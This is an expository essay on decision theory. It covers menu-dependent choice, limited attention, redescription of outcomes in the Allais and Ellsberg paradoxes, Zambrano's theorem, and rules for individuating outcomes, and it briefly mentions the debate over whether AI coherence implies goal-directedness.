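Someone is offered a small, a medium and a large slice of cake, and takes the medium one. When there are only the small and medium slices, she takes the small one. This violates α, because she chose the medium slice from the larger menu and rejected it from the smaller one. But as Baccelli and Mongin (2021) explain in *Can Redescriptions of Outcomes Salvage the Axioms of Decision Theory?*, she seems to be polite and always takes the second-largest slice. She follows the same rule both times, but which slice is second-largest depends on the menu.

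In the second example, an acquaintance invites someone to his home for tea. Given the choice between accepting and staying away, she accepts. But if he offers her a choice of tea or cocaine, she stays away. This violates α too, since she chooses staying away when the menu includes cocaine but not when cocaine is removed. She learns something from the offer of cocaine about how her acquaintance lives, and she no longer wants to have tea with him.

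Expected utility theory can explain the second example by a change in her credences. Suppose she assigns a utility of 4 to tea with a respectable acquaintance, −6 to tea with a drug user, −10 to having cocaine, and 0 to staying away. At first her credence that he uses drugs is 0.1, so going for tea has an expected utility of 0.9 × 4 + 0.1 × (−6) = 3, and she accepts. When he mentions cocaine, her credence rises to almost 1, the expected utility of tea falls to almost −6, and she stays away. Her utilities stay the same throughout, and both choices maximize expected utility given her credences at the time.

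In the cake example, how much the agent wants to take the medium slice depends on the other options, because taking it is polite when a larger slice is available and greedy when it isn't. A change in credences can't explain her choices, since she can see all the slices. An observer who describes the outcome only as "medium slice" leaves out whether taking it is polite, which she cares about.

Sen (1993), in *Internal Consistency of Choice*, concludes that we cannot tell whether someone's choices are consistent without referring to something outside those choices, such as her objectives, values or norms. The observer needs to know that the guest was being polite before he can say whether she contradicted herself.

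Adding the taxi to the list of options created a failure, but adding an option can also remove one. Suppose the guest took the medium slice from a plate of three, and an observer later lists only the small and medium slices. On his list she took the largest slice and broke her rule of taking the second-largest. If he adds the large slice, she kept to the rule. If he then invents an even larger fourth slice, she took the third-largest and broke it again. But her rule was about the slices on the plate when she reached for one, and a photograph of the table could show that there were three.

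Whether she was right to accept the invitation depends on the options she knew about. Suppose the acquaintance had cocaine in the kitchen and would have shared it, but never mentioned it. An observer who discovers this later can't conclude that she was wrong to accept the tea. He may add cocaine to the list of things she could have had, as long as he uses the credence she had when she accepted, without having heard the offer.

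### Choosing from what one notices

An observer often knows what was available but not what the agent noticed. Marketing researchers call the options she pays attention to her consideration set. For example, someone using a search engine may look only at the first page of results and pick the best item there. If her favorite item is on the second page, an observer who assumes she saw everything will wrongly conclude that she prefers the item she picked.

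However, if the observer can choose the consideration set freely, he can excuse anything. Let S be the menu, c(S) the option she takes from it, and Γ(S) the set of options she considers. He can say that she considered only the option she took:

Γ(S) = {c(S)}

If the observer says Ana noticed only the option she took, then it was the best of the options she considered. He can say this about every choice she makes, so comparing several choices won't reveal a failure to maximize. His claim also fits any ranking of the options, including one on which she always takes the worst one available. The friend's one-item menu has the same effect, though the friend claimed that Ana could do nothing else, rather than that she noticed nothing else.

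Masatlioglu and colleagues restrict this freedom with one condition. For every menu S and every option x on it:

Γ(S) = Γ(S \ x) whenever x is not in Γ(S)

Here S \ x is the menu with x removed. Removing an option she didn't notice should not change what she notices. A consideration set with this property is called an attention filter. Freer and Nosratabadi (2022) likewise argue that if a pattern of choice is due to inattention, removing an option the person doesn't notice should not affect what she chooses.

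The condition is plausible in many cases. If someone shopping for a computer has overlooked a model without realizing it, she won't notice when it sells out. Someone who considers only the three cheapest suppliers will consider the same three if a more expensive one goes out of business. The condition also holds if someone decides what to examine by weighing the likely benefit against the effort. If she has decided that no other option is worth examining, losing one of the options she ignored gives her no reason to examine another.

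But the condition can fail. Someone who gives up halfway through a long timetable might read a short one to the end, so removing a few routes she never reached could lead her to notice others.

Where the condition holds, an observer can infer some of what an agent noticed and prefers from a change in her choice. Suppose, as before, that Ana takes the bus when taxis are running and the train when they aren't. Removing the taxi changed her choice, so she must have noticed the taxi when it was available. Since she still took the bus, she prefers it to the taxi. Her two choices violate α, but they don't show that she is inconsistent, because she may prefer the train to the bus and have overlooked the train when taxis were available.

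No choices among just three options could contradict this theory. Removing an option she didn't take can change her choice only if at least two options remain, so she has to start with all three. Her choice from all three can show that she prefers the option she took to one or both of the others, but it can't also show the reverse.

With four options, a contradiction is possible. Suppose Ana makes these choices on four mornings:

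| Available | Ana takes |
|---|---|
| Train, bus, taxi | Train |
| Train, taxi | Taxi |
| Train, bus, bicycle | Bus |
| Bus, bicycle | Bicycle |

She switches from the train to the taxi when the bus is no longer available on the second morning, so she must have noticed the bus on the first. She took the train that morning, so she prefers the train to the bus. She switches from the bus to the bicycle when the train is no longer available on the fourth morning. By the same reasoning, she noticed the train on the third morning and prefers the bus to the train. No single ranking can include both preferences, so an observer can't explain these choices by inattention unless he gives up the condition or supposes that her ranking changed.

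Masatlioglu and colleagues prove that someone's choices fit their theory, which combines a single ranking with an attention filter, if and only if the preferences revealed in this way never form a cycle. They give an example with five options in which the cycle has three steps.

A set of choices can pass this test even when inattention didn't affect them. The polite guest takes the medium slice from three and the small slice from two, which is the same pattern as Ana's bus and train. The theory of limited attention implies that she prefers the medium slice to the large one and that she overlooked a slice, either the small one on the plate of three or the medium one on the plate of two. But she may have seen every slice and wanted the largest. Her choices alone can't show whether she was polite or inattentive, though the host could find out by asking her which slices she saw.

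## When the outcomes are described after the act

Suppose everyone agrees on Ana's options and credences. She could have taken the train, with a 0.9 chance of being on time, but she took the bus, with a 0.6 chance. A friend can still defend her by deciding afterward how to describe the outcomes. Until now, "late" has had a utility of 0 however she traveled. The friend splits it into two outcomes, leaving "late after a train ride" at 0 but giving "late after a quiet bus ride" a utility of 0.8, since she could rehearse her answers on the bus. The bus then has an expected utility of 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.92. The train still has 0.9, so under this description she maximized expected utility.

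He couldn't have reached this result just by making lateness less bad. If "late" were still one outcome with a utility of 0.8, the train would score 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.98 and still beat the bus. The train wins whenever being on time is better than being late and lateness is equally bad by bus or train. Once he has divided the outcome, the bus is the better option if arriving late by bus has a utility above 0.75. He doesn't have to claim that Ana hoped to be late or that she trusted the bus more than she did.

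Decision theorists call this move redescription. It divides outcomes more finely, so that choices that seemed inconsistent no longer conflict.

### A utility function for every act

The friend needed a plausible story about rehearsing. If he is free to describe outcomes in any way at all, he can do without one, because the following recipe works for every act:

1. Treat the whole history of what happens, including what the agent does, as the outcome.
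2. Find out which act she performed.
3. Give every history that contains this act a utility of 1, and every other history a utility of 0.
4. Calculate the expected utilities.

In every state, taking the bus leads to a history in which Ana takes the bus. The bus's expected utility is therefore 0.54 + 0.36 + 0.06 + 0.04 = 1, and the train's is 0. Her credences make no difference, because they always add up to 1. If she had taken the train, the same method would have given the train 1 and the bus 0.

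The recipe also works for a series of choices, if the observer gives a utility of 1 only to histories that contain the whole series. The tenant's three swaps led to a contradiction only because we assumed she would rather have $100 than $97 in the same apartment. An observer who uses whole histories can instead assign a utility of 1 to "$97 after three swaps" and 0 to "$100 after declining every offer". *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* notes that the money-pump argument makes substantive assumptions about what the agent ultimately cares about. Those assumptions exclude an agent with these utilities.

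This observer can accept that the tenant has strict preferences, unlike an observer who gives every outcome the same utility, because he describes each thing she did as strictly better than the alternatives.

The recipe also works for things that aren't agents. Suppose we attribute to a rock at the foot of a hill a strongest preference to stay where it is, or to roll if something bumps it. The rock then maximizes expected utility in both cases. Schwarz's account of options would exclude the rock, since no change in its beliefs and desires would move it, but the formula alone does not. These preferences don't help anyone predict what the rock will do, because an observer has to know what it does before he can write them down.

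The same point has come up in a debate about whether advanced AI systems will pursue goals. Some people expect these systems to become more coherent, meaning closer to maximizing the expected value of some utility function, and infer that they will pursue goals. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* objects that any history of behavior is consistent with coherence, because the system could have a utility function that ranks that history above all others. Coherence therefore doesn't logically require goal-directed behavior, and the inference needs a further premise about what the systems will want.

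### The Allais choices

The best-known use of redescription concerns two choices that the economist Maurice Allais published in 1953. Baccelli and Mongin present them with an urn of 100 numbered balls. Someone will draw one ball, and the prizes are in millions of French francs. The agent chooses between gambles K and L, and then between gambles M and N:

| | Balls 1–10 | Ball 11 | Balls 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
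| K | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| L | 500 | 0 | 100 |
| M | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| N | 500 | 0 | 0 |

Allais thought it reasonable to choose K over L and N over M. K makes the agent rich for certain, and a cautious person might not risk that for a chance at 500 million. With either M or N she will probably get nothing, so she may as well try for the larger prize. Allais also argued that the 1% chance of drawing ball 11 affects her differently in the two choices, because it is the only ball that gives her nothing in L but one of 90 that give her nothing in N.

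No utilities for the amounts of money fit both choices. If she prefers K to L, then

u(100) > 0.10·u(500) + 0.01·u(0) + 0.89·u(100)

and subtracting 0.89·u(100) from both sides leaves

0.11·u(100) > 0.10·u(500) + 0.01·u(0).

If she prefers N to M, then

0.10·u(500) + 0.90·u(0) > 0.11·u(100) + 0.89·u(0)

and subtracting 0.89·u(0) from both sides leaves

0.10·u(500) + 0.01·u(0) > 0.11·u(100).

This is the reverse of what her first choice implied.

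The table shows where the conflict comes from. K pays the same as L on balls 12–100, and M pays the same as N. Without that column, the choice between K and L is identical to the choice between M and N. Under Savage's sure-thing principle, a column in which both options have the same outcome should not affect which one the agent prefers. So anyone who prefers K to L should prefer M to N.

A defender of the theory can reply that the table leaves out regret. If she takes L and someone draws ball 11, she will regret having given up a certain fortune, but if she takes N and the same ball comes up, she will mind less because she would probably have got nothing anyway. The defender therefore changes L's outcome on ball 11 to "nothing, with regret" and leaves N's as plain "nothing".

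The contradiction then disappears. Suppose nothing has a utility of 0, 100 million a utility of 1, 500 million a utility of 1.2, and nothing with regret a utility of −2. K then has an expected utility of 1, and L has 0.12 − 0.02 + 0.89 = 0.99. M has 0.11 and N has 0.12, so Allais's choices of K over L and N over M both maximize expected utility. With these figures, regret has to lower utility by more than 1, which is the amount 100 million francs would add. If 500 million had a utility of only 1.11, a reduction of slightly more than 0.1 would be enough.

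Regret may not be the right explanation for everyone who makes these choices. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* describes someone near death who faces choices like these on behalf of his children. The draw will happen after he dies, and the children will never hear about it, so nobody will feel regret or frustration. He might still make the same choices because he likes predictable outcomes. Schwarz suggests describing the bad outcome as "nothing, having taken an avoidable risk". The choice between M and N has no safe option, so this description applies only to L, and the contradiction disappears again.

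### What regret does and doesn't explain

Baccelli and Mongin object that the defender has put regret in only one cell of the table. If the agent takes K and someone draws ball 5, she wins 100 million but could have won 500 million, and she may regret that too. If she takes N and ball 11 comes up, she could have had 100 million by taking M. Once the defender fills in every cell, regret no longer obviously favors Allais's choices.

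To find out, they apply minimax regret, an established rule for avoiding regret. For each gamble, the agent works out how much better the other would have been on each ball, and she picks the gamble whose largest regret is smaller. With the utilities above, K's largest regret is 1.2 − 1 = 0.2, on balls 1–10, and L's is 1 − 0 = 1, on ball 11, so she picks K. The differences between M and N are the same, so she picks M too. The rule compares gambles ball by ball, and on balls 12–100 neither choice gives her anything to regret. It therefore obeys the sure-thing principle and so can't produce Allais's pair.

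Some regret theories can recover Allais's choices, but only with an extra assumption. Baccelli and Mongin note that the theory of Loomes and Sugden (1982) can do so if independent draws settle the gambles, because they then cannot be compared ball by ball.

With disappointment, the agent instead compares what she got with what the same gamble might have given her. L pays 139 million on average and N pays 50 million, so getting nothing falls much further short of what she expected from L than from N. Suppose that shortfalls of up to 50 million don't bother her, while a shortfall of 139 million lowers her utility by 2 units. The four gambles then have the same scores as before, 1, 0.99, 0.11 and 0.12, and she makes Allais's choices. But how bad it is to draw ball 11 now depends on what she could have won with balls 12–100, which the sure-thing principle was supposed to rule out.

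A full account of regret thus preserves the principle but fails to explain the choices, whereas disappointment explains the choices but violates the principle. The defender could return to his fine-grained descriptions and say that L and N never had the same outcome on ball 11, so the principle doesn't apply. Baccelli and Mongin accept that this avoids a violation, but they consider it a trivial success. They want the principle, together with a good description, to imply that someone who chooses K should choose N.

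Allais's agent isn't irrational if she cares about something the table left out and her choices fit expected utility theory once the table includes it. But anyone who claims that the theory explains her choices has to do more than describe the outcomes in a way that makes those choices fit.

### Tversky's warning

An observer should sometimes redescribe the outcomes. In an example by the economist Mark Machina, a mother has one treat and two children, Abbie and Ben. She would rather toss a coin for the treat than give it directly to either child. If the only outcomes are "Abbie gets it" and "Ben gets it", the coin toss's expected utility is the average of their utilities, so it can't be higher than both. But the mother cares about fairness, so Abbie winning the treat in a fair draw is a different outcome for her from Abbie simply receiving it. An observer who called her irrational would be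 mistaken, because his description of the outcomes left out this difference.

Decision theorists noticed early on that this freedom causes problems. Baccelli and Mongin quote Howard Raiffa's 1968 complaint that with such descriptions "no longer is zero the same as zero". In 1975, the psychologist Amos Tversky discussed the regret defense of the Allais choices and warned that without constraints, someone can always interpret the outcomes so that the axioms hold, and then "the theory becomes empty from both descriptive and normative standpoints".

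A theory is empty as a description if it allows every possible observation. An economist who adds regret to the outcomes whenever a subject picks N, and leaves it out whenever she picks M, has not predicted the subject's choice. In *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, Schwarz accepts that no behavior on its own conflicts with expected utility maximization, since the agent may have a basic desire to behave that way. He doesn't think this is necessarily a problem, because many respectable scientific theories make predictions only when combined with other assumptions. We can safely assume that players at a world chess championship want to win and can see where the pieces are. If one of them gives away his queen for nothing, the theory and these assumptions together imply that something has gone wrong.

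Tversky's complaint about norms is harder to answer in this way. People should be able to learn from a norm that some choices are mistakes. If an agent who has chosen K asks whether she should then take M or N, and the answer is that either will be right under some later description, she gets no advice. She can get some by asking herself how much she would mind ending up with nothing in each case. But then her actual attitudes restrict the description, whereas Tversky was writing about redescription without constraints. Philosophers have responded to this problem by proposing rules for when an observer may divide an outcome.

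### A theorem about umbrellas

Leaving the agent's beliefs open can also make the theory compatible with everything, without any redescription. Zambrano (2004), in *Testable implications of subjective expected utility theory*, does this while keeping the outcomes simple and the utilities constant. In his example, an analyst who knows nothing about a person's preferences or beliefs records each day whether she carries an umbrella and whether it rains.

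Zambrano gives her a utility of 1 for having an umbrella in the rain or no umbrella in the sun, and 0 otherwise. He says that her credence in rain was 3/4 on each day that she carries the umbrella and 1/4 on each day that she leaves it at home. Whatever she did therefore had an expected utility of 3/4, and the alternative had 1/4. He also assumes that she cares only about the current day. If she carried an umbrella every day through a ten-year drought, the analyst would conclude that she thought rain was likely on each of those days.

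The forecaster's beliefs may be very strange, but they are consistent. Zambrano shows that they can all come from a single probability distribution over all possible sequences of weather, which the forecaster updates each day in the standard Bayesian way.

His theorem generalizes the example. For any infinite sequence of acts and conditions of the environment, there are beliefs, utilities and a rate of discounting the future under which the acts maximize expected utility. The utilities are not the same for every act, so the result doesn't depend on making the agent indifferent to everything. The theorem assumes that the agent has at least two acts and that the environment has at least as many possible conditions as she has acts, so that each act can have a condition that suits it. Most importantly, it assumes that the analyst sees only the sequence and can choose both the agent's utilities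 and the set of possibilities she has beliefs about.

The theory regains some content when the analyst knows more about her beliefs. Knowing that she considers the order of wet and dry days irrelevant isn't enough, because he can still say that she was always certain of one fixed chance of rain and give her utilities that make her exactly indifferent at that chance. But suppose he also knows that she started out uncertain about the chance and has been learning it from the weather. Her credence must then approach the actual frequency of rain. Utilities that make her indifferent at one frequency won't do so at another, so he can no longer explain every sequence with utilities that don't depend on the true chance.

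Zambrano calls his result an extreme benchmark, since analysts usually know something about the people they study. In experiments, they can set the payoffs in advance. In *Decision Making under Uncertainty*, Echenique, Imai and Saito (2019) tested how students and a large sample of the U.S. population responded to price changes. Most people's choices were consistent with maximizing some utility function but not with subjective expected utility theory. When prices changed, a majority changed their choices in the direction the theory predicts, but not by enough to be fully consistent with it. So people's choices can conflict with the theory when an experimenter has fixed what they are choosing between.

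### Goals and beliefs for any system

Zambrano's analyst sees one sequence of acts. Two papers by the same researchers suggest that an observer who also knew what the agent would have done in every other situation might still not find a failure to maximize expected utility.

The philosopher Daniel Dennett used the term "intentional stance" for explaining a system's behavior by treating it as if it had beliefs and goals. *Formalising the intentional stance 1* (McGregor, timorl and Virgo, 2025) gives a mathematical version of this idea. In this version, a system receives one of finitely many inputs and produces one of finitely many outputs at each time step. The observer knows the system's whole policy, which is the probability of each output after any sequence of inputs and outputs.

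The observer then invents an environment for the system. The environment responds to the system's outputs and supplies its inputs. At each step it may also produce a success signal, which the system can't observe directly. The environment represents what the system "believes" about its surroundings, and success represents its "goal". Whatever the system's real environment is, the observer may attribute these beliefs and this goal to the system if no other policy would give it a higher probability of succeeding at least once in the invented environment.

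McGregor and colleagues show that every system's policy is optimal for some invented environment, although the interpretation may be trivial. For example, if success is impossible whatever the system does, every policy is equally good. They therefore also ask when a system's policy is the only optimal one for some environment. In *Formalising the intentional stance 2*, McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025) prove that this is possible for all deterministic systems, meaning those that leave nothing to chance, and for no others.

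For a deterministic system, the observer can invent an environment in which any departure from what the system actually does permanently rules out success. This extends the method of giving 1 to the act performed and 0 to everything else, so that it covers everything the system would do. No environment makes a system that acts at random uniquely best. If it goes left half the time and right half the time, its probability of success is the average of the probabilities for always going left and always going right, so at least one of those policies does at least as well as the mixture.

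Systems with limited abilities are an exception, which McGregor and colleagues illustrate with a version of the absent-minded driver puzzle. A driver needs to take the second of two exits that look the same, but he can't remember whether he has already passed one. If he always exits, he leaves too early, and if he never exits, he misses both. If he exits randomly with probability 1/2 at each exit, he has a 1/4 chance of taking the right one, which is better than any other policy he can follow without memory.

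These theorems concern the probability of success rather than utilities in general, and they establish only which interpretations are consistent, not which are natural or useful. McGregor and colleagues suspect that it would rarely if ever help to explain a real agent's behavior by saying that the agent believes it will fail unless it does exactly what it does. Still, the results show that knowing how a system would behave in every situation does not by itself limit what an observer can attribute to it.

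### Choices that nobody offered

Ana may still have failed to maximize expected utility, even if no observed act can refute the theory. For every act there is some description on which it was best, but that description may not be true of the person who performed it.

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that a person ranks lotteries (gambles with known probabilities) by expected utility if and only if her preferences satisfy certain axioms. The axioms apply to her preferences among all possible lotteries over the outcomes, most of which she will never face. A description that fits her choices so far therefore covers only a tiny part of what the axioms require.

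The friend's figure of 0.8 means that being late after a quiet bus ride is as good for Ana as a gamble with an 80% chance of being on time and a 20% chance of being late by train. So if she had instead faced a choice in which the bus was certain to be late, she should still have taken it unless the train had at least an 80% chance of being on time. Suppose she would have taken the train even if that chance had been only 5%. Then a late bus ride has a utility of at most 0.05 for her, and the bus she took has an expected utility of at most 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.62. The train's was 0.9, so she failed to maximize expected utility, even though she never faced the choice that would have shown it.

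She might also have preferences that no utility for a late bus ride fits. Suppose the bus is certain to be late, and she would take it if the train had a 50% chance of being on time, but would take the train if it had a 30% chance. The friend has to give a late bus ride a utility of at least 0.5 to explain the first preference and at most 0.3 to explain the second. Her preferences therefore violate the theory, but if her actual bus ride is the only choice she ever makes, nobody will observe a conflict, because that choice fits his figure of 0.8.

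The friend can try to divide the outcomes again. He might say that being late by bus when the train had a 50% chance is a different outcome from being late by bus when it had a 30% chance. If he treats each menu as an input and each choice as an output, the theorem about deterministic systems suggests that he can divide the outcomes this way for every choice she would make. This would then remove every conflict among the choices she is disposed to make, as well as among those she actually makes.

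But new outcomes bring new lotteries, and the axioms apply to those too. One axiom, Completeness, requires that for any two lotteries she either prefers one or is indifferent between them. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* points out a difficulty in the case of the mother's treat, where one outcome is that Abbie receives the treat without any chance process. To find this outcome's utility by von Neumann's method, we would ask how the mother feels about lotteries in which it is a prize. Such a lottery would be a chance process that gives Abbie the treat without a chance process, which is impossible, so the mother can hardly have a considered opinion about it.

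Ana faces the same problem when a choice in which the train had a 30% chance has "late by bus when the train had a 50% chance" as a possible result. If she has no preferences about such choices, she violates Completeness, so the friend hasn't shown that she satisfies the axioms. If he drops Completeness, he loses the proof that connected the axioms with expected utility. Schwarz is willing to let people care about anything, but he sees a real drawback in doing so, because it takes away both a popular way of defining utility and a popular argument for maximizing it.

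He mentions an alternative that avoids impossible lotteries. In the 1960s Ethan Bolker and Richard Jeffrey developed a theory in which a person has preferences among propositions, such as "either Abbie or Ben gets the treat". If each of two outcomes is possible, "one or the other happens" is possible too. But a person's choices are even less able to reveal such preferences, so someone might violate Bolker and Jeffrey's axioms without being disposed to do anything that would show it.

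That makes sense only if preferences are mental states. If they are just dispositions to choose, and the observer can distinguish outcomes as finely as they like, then no choice Ana makes can violate her preferences. Anyone who wants to say that she failed has to limit how finely outcomes can be distinguished.

The case for treating preferences as mental states is strongest when the agent knows that her actions conflict with her preferences. *The Utility-Maximizing Model of Rationality* describes a man called Sylvester who wants to be a dentist, to be a poet and to make a lot of money. He decides that he would be happier overall as a rich dentist. He then finds himself writing poems, going to readings and publishing a little magazine while he neglects his patients, and this troubles him deeply. An observer could say that Sylvester's priorities must have changed, so that "poor, but writing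 poetry" is now the outcome he ranks highest. Piper replies that if every end a person pursues rearranges his priorities in this way, the requirement to act consistently with them is empty. The observer also can't say that writing poetry wasn't really an action. Sylvester ranked his ends by how happy they would make him, and he knows that he is giving up happiness for his poems, so the observer's description is false even though it fits everything he does.

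## What lets a later description still show a failure

To recognize a false description, such as the one of Sylvester's priorities, an observer must be able to tell which differences between outcomes matter to the agent. Philosophers have proposed several rules for identifying these differences, and a case devised by John Broome shows how the rules differ.

### Maurice's cycle

A man called Maurice prefers staying at home to visiting Rome, visiting Rome to mountaineering, and mountaineering to staying at home. His preferences form a cycle, like the tenant's among apartments, but he can explain them. Cities bore him and mountains frighten him, yet he thinks it would be cowardly to stay at home when he could be mountaineering. He sees choosing Rome over the mountains as cultured rather than cowardly.

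Mamou (2018) explains in *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory* that an observer can remove the cycle by dividing "home" into two outcomes. Maurice then likes "home instead of Rome" best, followed by Rome, mountaineering and "home instead of mountaineering".

The same method removes any cycle. Filipović (2024), in *Normative Decision Theory and Reindividuation of the Outcomes*, applies it to Herb, an investor whose only objective is a high return. Herb prefers Fiat shares to Renault, Renault to Volkswagen, and Volkswagen to Fiat, because he hates the idea of buying certain shares when certain others are on offer. If "Fiat instead of Renault" and "Fiat instead of Volkswagen" are different outcomes, his preferences, like Maurice's, no longer form a cycle.

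Maurice's four outcomes make six pairs, but only three of those pairs are choices he could face. For example, he can't choose between "home instead of Rome" and mountaineering, because if mountaineering were the alternative, staying home would be "home instead of mountaineering". The three possible choices connect the four outcomes in a line, so his preferences in them can't form a cycle. Broome calls preferences between options a person could face practical preferences. He concludes that if rationality requires only consistency, and outcomes may be divided without limit, rationality doesn't restrict practical preferences at all.

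Baccelli and Mongin discuss three rules for limiting the division. They take one from Broome's own text and the other two from Lara Buchak's formulations of ideas from James Dreier and Philip Pettit.

| Rule | Two outcomes are different if and only if |
|---|---|
| Broome | they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other |
| Dreier | the agent actually prefers one to the other |
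| Pettit | they differ in a property that the agent wants or doesn't want |

### Good reasons and the agent's own reasons

By Broome's rule, Maurice's two ways of staying at home are different outcomes only if there is a good reason to prefer one of them. According to Filipović, Broome thinks there is such a reason if refusing the mountains would be cowardly, since cowardice makes an outcome worse. If refusing wouldn't be cowardly, "home" is a single outcome and Maurice's preferences are irrational. Herb's preferences can't be defended this way, because a Fiat share pays the same return whichever other share he could have bought.

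It is hard to say what counts as a good reason. Filipović imagines that Maurice would spend his time at home watching a documentary about mountains, and would feel silly doing so after turning down real mountains. We can't tell whether feeling silly makes it rational to separate the outcomes unless we already know whether such feelings can make one outcome rationally worse than another, which the rule was supposed to help us decide. If Maurice's feeling silly counts, it is also unclear why Herb's hatred doesn't.

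Dreier raises a different objection. Suppose that refusing the mountains would be cowardly, but this has never occurred to Maurice, and he hasn't noticed that his preferences form a cycle. By Broome's rule his preferences are consistent, because there is a good reason to separate the outcomes. But Maurice's preferences aren't based on that reason, and Dreier points out that his apparent inconsistency may therefore be real.

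Ana's friend could exploit the same gap. Many sensible people would want a quiet seat before an interview, so Broome's rule may well let him treat "late after a quiet bus ride" and "late after a train ride" as different outcomes, even though Ana didn't want a quiet seat. He needs to know which desires she had, and the rule only identifies those that would have been reasonable.

Dreier would ask Maurice whether he cares that going mountaineering means not staying at home. Dreier would also ask him to imagine the impossible choice between "home instead of Rome" and mountaineering. If Maurice would take the first, then he dislikes staying at home to avoid the mountains, not staying at home in itself.

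Mamou objects that someone could fail this test and still be rational. Mauricette has the same cycle as Maurice, but for different reasons. She loves skiing, so she prefers mountaineering to home, and she loves cities, so she prefers Rome to mountaineering. But she gets homesick if she goes to Rome when she could have stayed at home, so she prefers home to Rome. Nothing suggests that she prefers "home instead of Rome" to mountaineering, yet her preferences make sense. Alanis is just like Mauricette except that she does have this preference. Alanis passes the test, although the preference doesn't explain her cycle.

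In both cases, the observer's question has to fit the explanation he proposes. To defend Mauricette, he should split the outcome "Rome" in two, because her feelings about Rome change. He then has to claim that she ranks "Rome instead of mountaineering" first, followed by mountaineering, home and "Rome instead of home", and should ask her about that ranking. Mamou thinks it unreasonable to make people work through many impossible choices before we accept that they are rational, and regards their answers as evidence at best. But if the observer's description is a reconstruction, he is looking for evidence.

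Asking the agent may not work in harder cases. Baccelli and Mongin distinguish between whether an agent can see the difference a theorist draws between outcomes and whether she ranks those outcomes as he supposes. A guest may know which slice of cake is the polite one and not care. Someone who makes Allais's choices may say that she would have regretted losing a guaranteed fortune, but this doesn't tell us whether she divides the outcomes as the theorist does in his table.

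Pettit's rule avoids the impossible choices by separating outcomes according to the properties the agent cares about. Maurice doesn't want to be a coward, and "home instead of mountaineering" is cowardly, so it is a separate outcome. Cowardice can also come up in choices he really faces, such as whether to take the blame for a mistake at work. If he is happy to look like a coward everywhere else, the explanation is probably wrong. Baccelli and Mongin doubt that this rule is independent of Dreier's. They argue that the properties a person wants are her reasons for her preferences, so both rules should lead to the same descriptions. Of the three rules, they would choose Dreier's, and use Broome's as a charitable guess when it isn't practical to find out what the agent prefers.

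Under either Dreier's or Pettit's rule, Herb is consistent if he really hates buying Fiat when Volkswagen is available, but then a high return is not his only objective. If a high return is his only objective, the two Fiat outcomes are the same, and he has failed. Broome would say that even real hatred gives Herb no reason to distinguish the two outcomes. That is a criticism of what Herb wants, whereas failing to maximize expected utility is a conflict between what he wants and what he does. Broome is right that any pattern of practical preferences could then be consistent for somebody, but only for somebody with suitable desires, and Ana's friend has to show that she had them.

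### Turning a redescription into a theory

Baccelli and Mongin think all three rules miss the main problems because they apply to each redescription as it stands. One problem is incompleteness, as with the defender who put regret in only one cell of the Allais table. Another is logical triviality, since a redescription often saves an axiom only by stopping it from applying to the awkward choices. The third is isolation, since theorists have already studied regret, disappointment and social norms, and defenders usually ignore their results when they redescribe outcomes. Baccelli and Mongin therefore want the defender to develop his redescription into a full theory and see whether it still does what he wanted.

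Sen's examples do fairly well. Walter Bossert and Kotaro Suzumura have a theory in which a norm forbids some of the options on each menu, and property α applies only to the options that the norm permits. The polite guest takes the medium slice from three, but when there are only two slices the medium one is the largest, so the norm forbids it and α doesn't require her to take it. Bossert also has a theory for the invitation to tea, in which "tea" stands for a set of possible outcomes until the host mentions cocaine. Both theories are complete and connected to the rest of decision theory, but α holds in them only because it doesn't apply to these choices.

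The Allais redescription does worst, because no version that Baccelli and Mongin examine both explains the choices and preserves the sure-thing principle. The most successful case is one that Daniel Ellsberg published in 1961. In a simplified version, an urn contains one red ball and two others, each of which is black or yellow. Someone draws a ball, and the agent can win $100:

| | Red | Black | Yellow |
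|---|---|---|---|
| Bet on red | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Bet on black | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| Bet on red or yellow | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Bet on black or yellow | 0 | 100 | 100 |

An urn holds three balls. One is red and the other two are black or yellow, so the number of black balls could be zero, one or two. Ellsberg would rather bet on red than on black, which implies that red is more likely than black. He would also rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow". Yellow wins either way, so this preference implies that black is more likely than red. No credences fit both preferences. He has them because he likes to know the chances, which are one in three for red and two in three for "black or yellow". The chances of winning the other two bets depend on how many balls are black.

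A defender can describe the uncertainty more fully by numbering the balls. Ball 1 is red, and the agent doesn't know the colors of balls 2 and 3, or which number will come up. If each ball is equally likely to come up, each bet has a definite chance of winning for each way of coloring the balls. That chance depends on the coloring for the bets on black and on "red or yellow", but not for the other two:

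| Colors of balls 2 and 3 | Black, black | Black, yellow | Yellow, black | Yellow, yellow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bet on red | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Bet on black | 2/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| Bet on red or yellow | 1/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 1 |
| Bet on black or yellow | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 |

If winning has utility 1 and losing 0, these chances are also expected utilities. Theories of second-order expected utility apply a further function to these expected utilities before averaging across the columns. Suppose the four columns are equally likely and the function is the square root, which penalizes variation. The bet on red scores 0.58 and the bet on black 0.49, while "black or yellow" scores 0.82 and "red or yellow" 0.80. Ellsberg's preferences follow from the theory, so Baccelli and Mongin don't consider this success trivial.

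However, the defender succeeded by describing the states more fully and changing the formula, while leaving the outcomes as they were. Without the square root, the bets on red and black both average 1/3 and the other two both average 2/3, so someone who maximized expected utility with these credences would be indifferent in both choices. Ellsberg's preferences therefore still violate expected utility theory, even though they satisfy the new theory.

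A well-developed theory may also fail to describe the person. Buchak's *Revisiting Risk and Rationality* discusses Rhoda, who gives extra weight to the worse results of a gamble. Richard Pettigrew's general method redescribes people like her as expected utility maximizers by treating the same prize as a different outcome in each gamble. Suppose a gamble offers a 0.3 chance of a prize with utility 3, a 0.3 chance of one with utility 5 and a 0.4 chance of one with utility 6. Its expected utility is 4.8, but Rhoda values it at 4.14. Pettigrew's method changes the three utilities to 5.1, 5.5 and 2.4, which gives an expected utility of 4.14 but assigns the lowest utility to the best prize.

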